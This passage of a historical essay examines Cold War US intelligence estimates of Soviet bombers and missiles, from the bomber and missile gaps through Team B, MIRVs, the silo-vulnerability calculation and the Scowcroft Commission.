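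Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have acted on it, because the political damage would have been enormous if Truman had held back and the Soviets had then appeared to break through. Bundy regretted that nobody had proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests to Truman. Neither side could be sure of having a working weapon without a test, and each could detect the other's large explosions from outside its borders, so the Soviets would not have had to admit inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing such a ban. McMahon had objected that detecting a Soviet test would be of little use if the United States was by then too far behind, but York's dates suggest it would have had time to catch up. Neither government ever raised a ban with the other, so there is no direct evidence of how Stalin would have answered.

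## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954 to 1961

A Soviet hydrogen bomb threatened the United States only if an aircraft or rocket could carry it there. From the mid-1950s, American intelligence tried to forecast how many Soviet bombers, and later missiles, could reach the country. Each time it predicted about 500 within a few years, and the Soviet Union built far fewer.

### The bomber gap

American air attachés in Moscow first saw a new long-range jet bomber, which the Americans called the Bison, in the spring of 1954. At the Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955, they counted 28 Bisons flying past in three groups. Air Force Intelligence inferred that the Soviets had about twice that many. But according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have circled back in different formations.

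The air show caused the alarm, but analysts calculated most of the forecast from assumptions about Soviet production. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed the calculation in a 1983 book, and Bird and Bird reprint the chapter in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. All the Bisons came from a single factory in Moscow, and analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its output would rise along the same "learning curve" as an American aircraft plant's, and that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. These assumptions produced a forecast of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had separately concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy all the targets analysts thought they had in mind, so the forecast looked right. The 1956 NIE adopted the figure, and at one point the Air Force expected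 600 to 800 Bisons.

A small CIA team under the economist Edward Proctor undermined the forecast by studying the numbers on the aircraft's tails. The Air Force had assumed the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. Photographs showed tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making them in batches of five, which halved the estimated output and made the second shift and the second plant hard to believe. In July 1956 the CIA's new U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them.

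Official forecasts of Soviet bomber strength then fell quickly. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared two of them in a White House paper, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate was that the Soviets would have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959. The 1958 estimate for 1959 was 100 to 150.

The Soviets built between 93 and about 125 Bisons, depending on the source, and the aircraft fell well short of its intended range. The American bomber fleet meanwhile grew to more than 2,500. Fear of the Bison helped justify that fleet, but many of its aircraft were medium bombers that the Air Force had ordered before the 1955 air show. The U-2 photographs helped the White House refuse some Air Force requests for more B-52 heavy bombers.

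### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October a rocket of the same family put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch proved that the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, but not how many they were making or whether soldiers could keep one ready to fire. President Eisenhower said that the Soviets had merely put "one small ball in the air", and Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that his popularity plummeted. The first American ICBM, the Atlas, had failed in a test that June and did not fly its full range until November 1958.

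A month after Sputnik, Eisenhower received the secret Gaither Report, named after Rowan Gaither, the first chairman of the committee that wrote it. Eisenhower had appointed the committee to study civil defence, but its report covered much more. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground. Its recommendations included spreading the bombers over more bases, keeping some on alert, building shelters and buying more missiles.

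The argument about vulnerable bombers came largely from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, made the case publicly in his January 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He wrote that deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike, so comparing the number of missiles on each side missed the point. This was a better measure than Kennedy's ratio of two or three to one, but RAND still had to estimate the size of the Soviet attack, and it used the same forecasts as everyone else. According to Kaplan's chapter, when RAND's analysts wanted to test their conclusions against a small Soviet force, they assumed 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50, because the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors after 1958.

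### Counting missiles nobody had seen

On 12 November 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. The United States then planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready in 1960 and 65 in 1961. Kaplan says that Air Force Intelligence had changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the old number. He relied partly on interviews, and the matching figure does not prove his claim. But analysts still held the assumption behind the number, that the Soviets wanted enough weapons to destroy the same list of American targets.

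No American had seen a Soviet ICBM on an operational launcher. The forecasters worked from three things they could observe or assume:

- **Tests.** A radar in Turkey and other sensors let analysts count Soviet test flights and estimate each missile's size and weight. From the number of tests they judged how soon the missile would be ready.
- **Factories.** U-2 photographs showed the floor space of plants that might be making missiles. Analysts estimated output from this, again using a learning curve.
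- **Aims.** Analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases, and assumed that they would try to build about that many.

The test count was the best of the three, and it soon conflicted with the forecast. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, brought Thomas Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile. He told Dulles that the CIA's staff were misleading him and that the Soviets had carried out many more ICBM tests than the agency admitted. An Air Force colonel investigated and confirmed the CIA's figure of six. Lanphier could not believe this, because Convair needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile reliable, and six tests could not lead to 100 Soviet missiles by 1959 or 1960. His reasoning was sound, but the error was in the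 forecast. Dulles and his staff reluctantly reached that conclusion over the following months.

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also boasted of turning missiles out like sausages. *Closing the Missile Gap*, the CIA's internal history of the affair, later written by two of its analysts, Parkinson and Potter, found that a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted the mass-production claim as fact.

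In August 1959 a panel of missile engineers and officers advised Dulles on the evidence. They had expected the Soviets to have carried out 30 to 40 tests by then, but the total was 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. But it took the continued testing to mean that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely, and thought they might have as many as 400 to 500 by late 1962.

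### From what the Soviets could build to what they would build

The earlier forecasts had mostly described what Soviet industry could produce. NIE 11-8-59, which the Office of the Historian prints as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, tried to predict what the Soviets would actually produce. The agencies approved it on 9 February 1960. Its foreword called the judgement about Soviet goals the "critical feature" of the estimate.

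This was a sensible change, because a country seldom builds everything it can. But a government's goals are much harder to observe than its factories, and the agencies disagreed about what the Soviets wanted. Most thought they wanted a force large enough to deter the United States and, if war seemed certain, to strike first. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force Intelligence, thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", meaning a lead that would let them either impose their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power while suffering only acceptable damage. He added that everyone agreed the Soviets had the technology and industry for the larger force he predicted. The Air Force's higher numbers therefore came from its view of Soviet intentions.

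Using figures from Parkinson and Potter, the table compares the number of ICBM launchers projected in the estimate with the number American analysts later established. The last two columns show each projection divided by the later count.

| Date | Agencies' projection | Air Force projection | Later count | Agencies' error | Air Force's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 9 times | 9 times |
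| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35–50 times | 46 times |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7–9 times | 10 times |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4–5 times | 7 times |

The first row is in some ways the worst, because the agencies approved that estimate less than five months before the date it covered and still gave the Soviets nine times as many launchers as they had. The ratios for 1962 and 1963 look better only because the Soviets had begun to deploy a newer missile by then. The agencies' error in number of launchers kept growing, from 31 in mid-1960 to between 259 and 359 in mid-1963.

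The estimate named 1961 as the Soviets' best chance to gain a decided advantage. But even with these inflated numbers, it did not predict that they could win a war. It said that after a perfectly timed surprise attack they would still have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, aircraft carriers and missile submarines at sea, and whatever else survived. The claim of a gap was wrong by a factor of 35 or more for 1961, and the agencies that made it did not fully support the claim of Soviet advantage that politicians attached to it.

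### The Senate hearing and the 1960 campaign

Politicians who had heard the old numbers suspected that the administration was now hiding the truth. In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, explaining that the analysts now asked what the Soviets intended to do. A week later, on 29 January, Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles before a joint hearing of two Senate committees to explain why the "yardstick" had changed.

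Dulles replied that the new figures were based on better evidence as well as a new measure. He showed the senators that 15 of the 21 successful long-range Soviet firings had taken place in 1959, at a measured pace. He said that "for planning purposes" the Soviets already had about ten operational ICBMs. The committees' lawyer cross-examined him until 5.35 p.m., and Dulles left so angry that he ordered an immediate increase in the CIA's work on missiles.

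Eisenhower was calmer, partly because he had asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had relied on a second factory and production rates that never materialised. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2 flights but would not reveal them to his critics. Symington and his colleagues heard mainly the Air Force's figures and took official denials as a sign of foolishness or bad faith.

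A retired analyst wrote in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that Kennedy had merely reflected the estimates of the time when he campaigned on the missile gap in autumn 1960. The figures partly support this. The 140 to 200 Soviet launchers forecast for mid-1961 were 2.2 to 3.1 times the 65 missiles in the earlier American plan, which is close to Kennedy's "two or three to one". But by October 1960 the official forecasts for mid-1961 ranged from 50 to 200 launchers, and the lowest gave the Soviets no lead. Kennedy presented one side of a dispute as settled fact. Within a few years, some officials were warning of a "computer gap", a phrase modelled on "missile gap".

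### The year of the missing launchers

In early 1960 the Air Force had a long list of places where it suspected the Soviets were deploying ICBMs. Analysts from several agencies reviewed about 95 of them. By April they had confirmed only the already known test range at Tyuratam. They rated four other sites as possible and none as probable.

The CIA's analysts also looked for indirect signs of a large programme. They asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved, and calculated that 500 operational missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The Soviets could hardly have hidden that many workers, even if they could hide a launcher in a forest. The Air Force disagreed and argued that American intelligence was missing critical evidence. Some officers at Strategic Air Command thought the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

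The Air Force's position had some basis, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union and Eisenhower had stopped the overflights for 16 months for fear of provoking a crisis. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph two suspected ICBM sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the overflights ended for good.

Without photographs, the agencies' forecasts diverged further. In August 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the CIA's director forecast 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The document carried 36 dissenting footnotes and reported that the agencies could not positively identify a single operational launch site. It also reported that calculating Soviet needs from a list of American targets gave results "too various" to use, because small changes in the assumptions changed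 the results so much. Even without this calculation, which had been one of the main bases for the earlier forecasts, the agencies still predicted hundreds of launchers.

The best criticism came from Army Intelligence, which said that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", meaning searches that had found nothing, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistically high estimates. The Army had a motive for saying so, because a small Soviet missile force would weaken the Air Force's claim on the defence budget, and the Air Force had the opposite motive. The Army and Navy came closest, but even their forecast of 50 launchers for mid-1961 was more than 12 times the actual number.

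### How satellites and a spy closed the question

In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a reconnaissance satellite for the first time. The programme, code-named CORONA, had failed repeatedly since early 1959. According to Bird and Bird, this one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The early pictures were blurry, but they covered huge areas, and analysts could now see that many places on the Air Force's list had no missiles.

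Analysts learned why from other evidence. The Soviets were developing a replacement for their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6. In October 1960 a missile exploded on its pad at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Moscow Radio reported that he had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam and a three-month halt in testing, and gradually worked out that the missile had been a new type. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed this.

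The SS-6 worked well as a space rocket but was a poor weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds (some 230 tonnes), needed enormous support facilities, and used supercold propellant that crews could not leave in the missile for long. The analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and go ahead with a smaller successor. American forecasters had treated continued testing of the SS-6 as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers. Parkinson and Potter call the forecasters' ignorance of the Soviet decision the major flaw in NIE 11-8-59.

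Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began spying for the CIA and the British in 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted to seem to have a tremendous ICBM force when he had practically none. His account fitted the CIA's other evidence, and the agency did not rely on his word alone.

In June 1961 most of the intelligence agencies still put the current Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, while the Army and Navy said "a few". Analysts then identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs taken that June and July, and learned what such sites looked like. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued on 21 September, cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The later count for that date was 91. With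 good photographs, the agencies forecast nearly two years ahead more accurately than they had forecast five months ahead without them. The Air Force dissented again, putting the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expecting about 250 by mid-1963.

The Soviets had built many missiles, but most of them could not reach America. According to the September estimate, they had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. The agencies had already forecast this force accurately. Khrushchev boasted of enormous striking power, which he roughly had against West Germany but not against the United States.

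### Four missiles, or ten to twenty-five?

Many accounts say that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs in 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND and for the Kennedy administration, wrote in his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, that the 1961 estimate was four, all at Plesetsk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats his figure and his comparison with about forty American missiles.

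The Soviets had deployed four launchers, but neither of the 1961 estimates gave that number. The September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25. The low end allowed for a "token" salvo from a few launchers at the Tyuratam test range and one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk. The high end allowed for complexes that satellites had not yet found, since the agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas. A later National Intelligence Estimate, from late 1963, stated that the Soviets had limited the SS-6 to four launchers at one complex, and it counted the launchers at Tyuratam separately.

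Ellsberg may have been remembering how many launchers the analysts had located. On the September figures, the United States, with 40 missiles, had a lead of between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1. On the Air Force's figure of 50, the Soviets were still slightly ahead.

### The Gilpatric speech and the American build-up

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told WGBH that by February or March 1961 some members of the new administration had concluded that the claim of a missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off", judging by megatons, reliability and accuracy as well as the number of missiles. McNamara said as much to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had just won an election in which he campaigned on the gap.

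The government made its case in public that autumn, while confronting the Soviet Union over Berlin. On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric spoke to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts from the speech. Gilpatric listed American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, but avoided counting Soviet missiles. He said the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could hit by striking first. If that was true, a Soviet first strike made no sense. In a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said he had aimed the speech partly at Moscow because of Berlin.

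Khrushchev learned from the speech that his bluff had failed. He had announced the 50-megaton test of 30 October, the largest in history, four days before Gilpatric spoke, although some writers treat the test as his answer to the speech. The exposure of his weakness may have contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

The American build-up continued after the government learned that there was no gap. Kennedy had ordered faster production of Polaris missile submarines on 30 January 1961, ten days after taking office, and on 28 March he announced a second acceleration, to 29 submarines with 464 missiles. According to *Promise and Power*, Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, the total later rose to 41 submarines with 656 missiles. By 1967 the United States also had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. In March 1963 the intelligence agencies reported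 in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* that they had no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match, let alone exceed, the United States in intercontinental weapons.

By 1961, American officials were discussing a first strike of their own. *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (The American Prospect, 1994) published a record of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961 at which military and intelligence chiefs presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack. According to the magazine, some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that by late 1963 the United States would have a large enough missile lead for such an attack to succeed. Kennedy asked questions and told those present to keep the meeting secret. The United States never launched such an attack, although it came much closer than the Soviet Union to having the advantage that Americans had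 feared the Soviets would gain.

### Ellsberg's regret and the case for prudence

Ellsberg had worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND, believing he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack, and had not joined its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. The new evidence showed him that the Soviets had chosen not to build many more ICBMs in the years after their first test, though they could have, and those were the only years in which such missiles might have disarmed the United States. He concluded that the premise of his work, that Soviet leaders were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, was probably false. He later called his part in the missile effort the greatest mistake of his life.

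His inference is strong insofar as a government determined to attack America, or to blackmail it with the threat of attack, would hardly have let its best opportunity pass. But the missing missiles are weaker evidence of Soviet aims in general, because the SS-6 was clumsy enough that even a hostile government might have waited for a better missile. In September 1961 the American agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

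Critics of the build-up also say that it made long-range missiles arrive sooner. It probably did, though how much sooner is uncertain. The United States was already testing the Atlas before the Soviet ICBM flew, so it would have had some ICBMs in the early 1960s even without the fear of a missile gap. That fear more likely affected how many it built and how fast.

The main defence of the officials who believed in the gap is that they had to plan without knowing how many launchers the Soviets had. Until the satellites flew, nobody could rule out launchers that had not been found. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". If the Air Force had been right and the government had done nothing, the Soviets might have been able to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground, which was a much greater risk than overspending on missiles.

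Prudence justifies some of the American measures better than others. Dispersing bombers, keeping some in the air and sending missiles to sea were reasonable precautions because they made a surprise attack less attractive whether the Soviets had 4 missiles or 400. Prudence is a weaker argument for building 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because the United States deployed all of them after September 1961, by which time it had the missing evidence. Officials could reply that, according to the September estimate, the Soviets might add 100 to 150 launchers a year from 1963, and that silos take years to build. But McNamara conceded in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

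In 1960, Army Intelligence kept its judgement of the facts separate from its advice on what to prepare for. In August it judged that at the start of the year the Soviets had had only an emergency ability to fire a few ICBMs, probably from their test range. It added that for planning purposes it was "prudent to assume" that they had a small operational force. In Congress and on the campaign trail, politicians dropped this distinction and treated the planning assumption as a count of Soviet missiles.

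## Multiple warheads, the "window of vulnerability" and missile defence, 1967 to 1987

McNamara did not want more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles, but American planners kept adding Soviet targets to their lists. Engineers offered a way to hit more targets with the same number of missiles by putting several separately aimed warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), on each one. The United States deployed the first MIRVs in June 1970. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 with much larger missiles, and by the end of the decade influential Americans were warning that these could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos.

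### How one missile came to carry several warheads

A missile's main engines burn for only a few minutes, and then an ordinary warhead coasts to its target. On a missile with MIRVs, a small extra stage called the "bus" carries the warheads after the main engines stop. It releases one warhead, changes its own course and speed slightly, and releases the next, so that each falls on a different target.

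According to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, the bus descended directly from two earlier vehicles that could put several satellites into different orbits after a single launch. The weapons laboratories also had to make hydrogen bombs small enough for one missile to carry several. Each of the three warheads on a Minuteman III had a yield of about 170 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), compared with 1.2 megatons for the single warhead on the first Minuteman.

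Buchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a secret history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, says the United States invented MIRVs mainly to hit more targets and to get past the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow and might build elsewhere. *The Origin of MIRV* argues that the wish to hit more targets came first. It quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who told the Senate that planners in 1961–62 had found more aim points than they had Minuteman missiles. McNamara stressed the Soviet defences. He also liked MIRVs because they helped him refuse the Joint Chiefs' requests for more missiles.

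The threat from Soviet missile defences soon shrank. In the late 1960s American intelligence thought the Soviets might deploy as many as 7,000 defensive launchers, but a 1972 treaty and its 1974 protocol limited each country to 100. The United States kept its MIRVs anyway. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled that the government "did not really consider giving them up".

The United States could have tried to stop multiple warheads earlier. An advisory committee under John McCloy told the Nixon administration that the United States could monitor a ban on testing them without inspectors on Soviet soil. Arms Control Wonk (2016) concludes that the administration rejected the idea mainly to keep its freedom of action. Herbert York doubted that the technology could easily have been headed off. In *Origins of MIRV*, he described so many separate projects leading to it that cancelling some of them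 would not have changed the result. His account is a good argument against blaming any one project, but a test ban would have stopped all of them at the same late stage.

According to Buchonnet, one inherent disadvantage of MIRVs was that they left fewer hard targets to draw enemy fire. An enemy that destroys a silo holding three warheads removes all three. This mattered little while the Soviet Union's accurate missiles carried only one warhead each. Sending two warheads at each of 1,000 silos would have taken 2,000 missiles, and the Soviets had about 1,400. With ten warheads on each missile, the same attack would take 200.

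The Soviets could do this because their missiles were so big. The American government had settled the size of the Minuteman in the 1950s, when its solid-fuel engines were at the limit of what engineers could build, and never paid for a much larger missile and silo. The Soviet SS-17 carried four warheads, the SS-19 six and the SS-18 eight or ten. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), the American land-based force had about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union had caught up by then and was adding about 500 a year. The United States had multiple warheads four years before the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union gained more from them, at least on land.

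### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed a group of outside experts to study the evidence behind the National Intelligence Estimates and write a rival assessment. Members of the president's intelligence advisory board had asked for this because they thought the Estimates were complacent. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the group, which was known as Team B. Its report, which the CIA has released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked people who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

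Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. In Team B's view, Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war, and were building the forces to do it. Even without a war, superiority would help them make other countries comply. Team B suggested that the threat might peak soon, "say, in 1980 to 1983".

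These were mainly claims about what the Soviets wanted. Team B said that it had not assessed the Soviets' chances of success and had considered American forces only for perspective. Its report could therefore support a claim that a gap existed, but a claim of decisive advantage needed a comparison of Soviet and American forces, which Team B had not made.

The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and other experts, took the case to the public, campaigning against détente, the easing of tension with Moscow, and against the SALT agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze, one of its leaders, had also advised Team B. In 1967 he had explained the merits of MIRVs to Congress, saying that ten 50-kiloton warheads could destroy ten times as many airfields as a single ten-megaton warhead, and up to 1.7 times as many missile silos.

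An argument emerged in the late 1970s that the Soviets could use about 210 of their 1,400 ICBMs to destroy some 90 per cent of America's. The United States would still have submarines and bombers, but supporters said it would have lost the only weapons that could quickly destroy Soviet silos. The president could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviets would have more than enough missiles left to destroy American cities in reply, so he would have to give in. Since both governments could work this out in advance, the Soviets might get their way in a crisis without firing anything.

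The "window of vulnerability" was expected to last from the early 1980s, when the Soviets would have enough accurate missiles, until new American missiles arrived later in the decade. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Henry Kissinger expected five to seven dangerous years. It also pointed out that nobody could cite a Soviet authority in support of the theory.

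### The silo calculation

The claim about 90 per cent came from a standard formula. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ aiming error)²)

The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. The aiming error is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If the two are equal, a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Halving the aiming error raises that chance to about 94 per cent, while getting the same improvement from a bigger explosion would take roughly eight times the yield. Small warheads could threaten silos because accuracy matters far more than yield.

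Suppose the ratio of lethal radius to aiming error is 1.2. Its square is 1.44, and 0.5 to the power of 1.44 is about 0.37, so a warhead that arrives has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If only 80 per cent of warheads work, the chance falls to about 51 per cent. A silo then has a 49 per cent chance of surviving one warhead and a 24.5 per cent chance of surviving two, so about 245 of 1,000 silos would remain if two warheads were aimed at each.

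These figures are close to the official ones. The Pentagon said in 1981 that each warhead on a ten-warhead SS-18 had a better than 50 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* reported. That year's National Intelligence Estimate gave two warheads a 75 to 80 per cent chance, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Small changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

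| Assumption, with two warheads per silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.2, 80% reliability | 245 |
| The same, but both warheads ride on one missile and all failures are of whole missiles | 309 |
| Aiming error of 400 metres instead of 250, so the ratio is 0.75 | 550 |
| Ratio of 1.67, the accuracy needed for 90% destruction | 100 |

Multiplying the two chances of survival assumes that the hits are independent, so that the first warhead's fate doesn't affect the second's. The second row shows what happens if both warheads share a missile that may fail. An attacker can avoid that by using warheads from different missiles, but other causes of dependence are harder to remove. The first explosion may destroy or deflect the second warhead, an effect that planners called fratricide. All the missiles may also miss in the same direction, because nobody had ever fired them along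 the Arctic route they would take in a war. Such an error could ruin the whole attack, which the Soviets would have had no chance to rehearse.

The calculation also leaves out most of America's warheads. The 245 surviving silos would hold more than 500. Once the United States had put MIRVs on its submarines, they carried over 5,000 warheads, so if half the submarines were in port and the Soviets sank all of those in port, some 2,500 would remain. Bombers that had taken off in time would carry more. According to a 1980 National Intelligence Estimate, the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy without the land-based missiles.

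Nitze and his allies knew this, but argued that a president would not dare to use such weapons. Part of their argument was technical, and *The Origin of MIRV* disputes it. The missiles on American submarines were about as accurate as some of the Minutemen, and in 1981 a senior Pentagon official, William Perry, told the Senate that the submarine missiles could attack many protected military targets and possibly some silos. The president therefore had options besides surrendering or destroying cities. The rest of their argument concerned the president's willingness to retaliate. A Soviet leader would have had to risk his country's survival on the assumption that, after an attack with some 2,000 nuclear warheads on American soil, the president would decide not to reply.

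### What Soviet records show

The Soviet Union did not have the accuracy that the calculation required. Podvig's evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The American agencies believed that the improved missiles the Soviets began testing in 1977 had an aiming error of 220 to 280 metres. In Soviet tests the error was about 350 to 430 metres, even over a shorter distance than the flight to the United States. In the third row of the table, an error of this size more than doubles the number of surviving silos. The Soviets did not deploy missiles accurate to 220 metres until 1988. By Podvig's calculation, in 1991 they barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited them with ten years earlier.

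American intelligence also overestimated how well Soviet missiles would survive an attack. Nitze, like Wohlstetter before him, considered not only how many missiles each side had but also what it would have left after a first strike. In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 about 670 Soviet silos could survive an American attack, while no more than about 17 American silos could survive a Soviet attack. They thought Soviet silos could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. In fact the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig estimates that in that year the Soviets could have counted on about 300 ICBMs for retaliation.

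The evidence about Soviet intentions is less conclusive, because a missile built to retaliate can also be used in a first strike. Podvig bases his case on where the Soviets put their effort. They spent heavily on silos, mobile missiles, early warning and electronics that could work after a nuclear attack. They also developed a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but dropped it, which a government set on destroying American silos would hardly have done.

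Former Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War gave a similar account, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They said they had built heavy land-based missiles because these were cheaper and because geography made it hard to deploy submarines. Nearly all of them had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Their satellites showed American silos close together with little protection, a strange arrangement for missiles meant to survive an attack.

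### How Team B's judgements held up

In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, reviewed Team B's record and found that virtually all its criticisms of the Estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It saw a relentless military build-up just as Soviet leaders were cutting back the rate of spending, which they did not raise again for nine years. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as Groves had reasoned about Germany in 1944.

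Garthoff had criticised such assessments since the 1970s, but these are matters of fact, and he also records a serious failure on the CIA's side. In 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles and would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970. They had 1,371. The agencies had overestimated the Soviet force before 1961 and then underestimated it. They had assumed that the Soviets would be content with enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had not been. Team B was right about this, and also that analysts had projected their own ideas onto Soviet leaders.

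In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, but that its members represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge which side's estimates were correct. Team B's defenders still value its criticisms of method. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B criticized still distort American assessments of adversaries.

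It is unclear how much Team B changed. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls it the turning point between the low estimates of the 1970s and the high ones of the 1980s, while Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small and that new evidence explains most of the later changes. Both sides overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The agencies put the aiming error of the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs at about 470 metres before Team B and about 400 metres afterwards. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres.

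### The Scowcroft Commission

The government spent years looking for somewhere safe to put its new ten-warhead missile, the MX. In 1976 Congress refused to pay for putting it in Minuteman silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts* describes one alternative, a 20-mile trench in which each missile would move back and forth underground. From 1979 to 1981 the official plan was to shuttle the missiles among many shelters, so the Soviets would not know which ones to attack.

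In 1983 President Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to settle the matter. The commission accepted that silos were becoming more vulnerable, but judged that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible because the United States had several kinds of forces. Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, while ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach the silos. If the Soviets fired both at once, the bomber bases would be hit first and the United States would have time to launch its ICBMs. If they delayed the submarines' missiles so that both landed together, the bombers would have time to escape.

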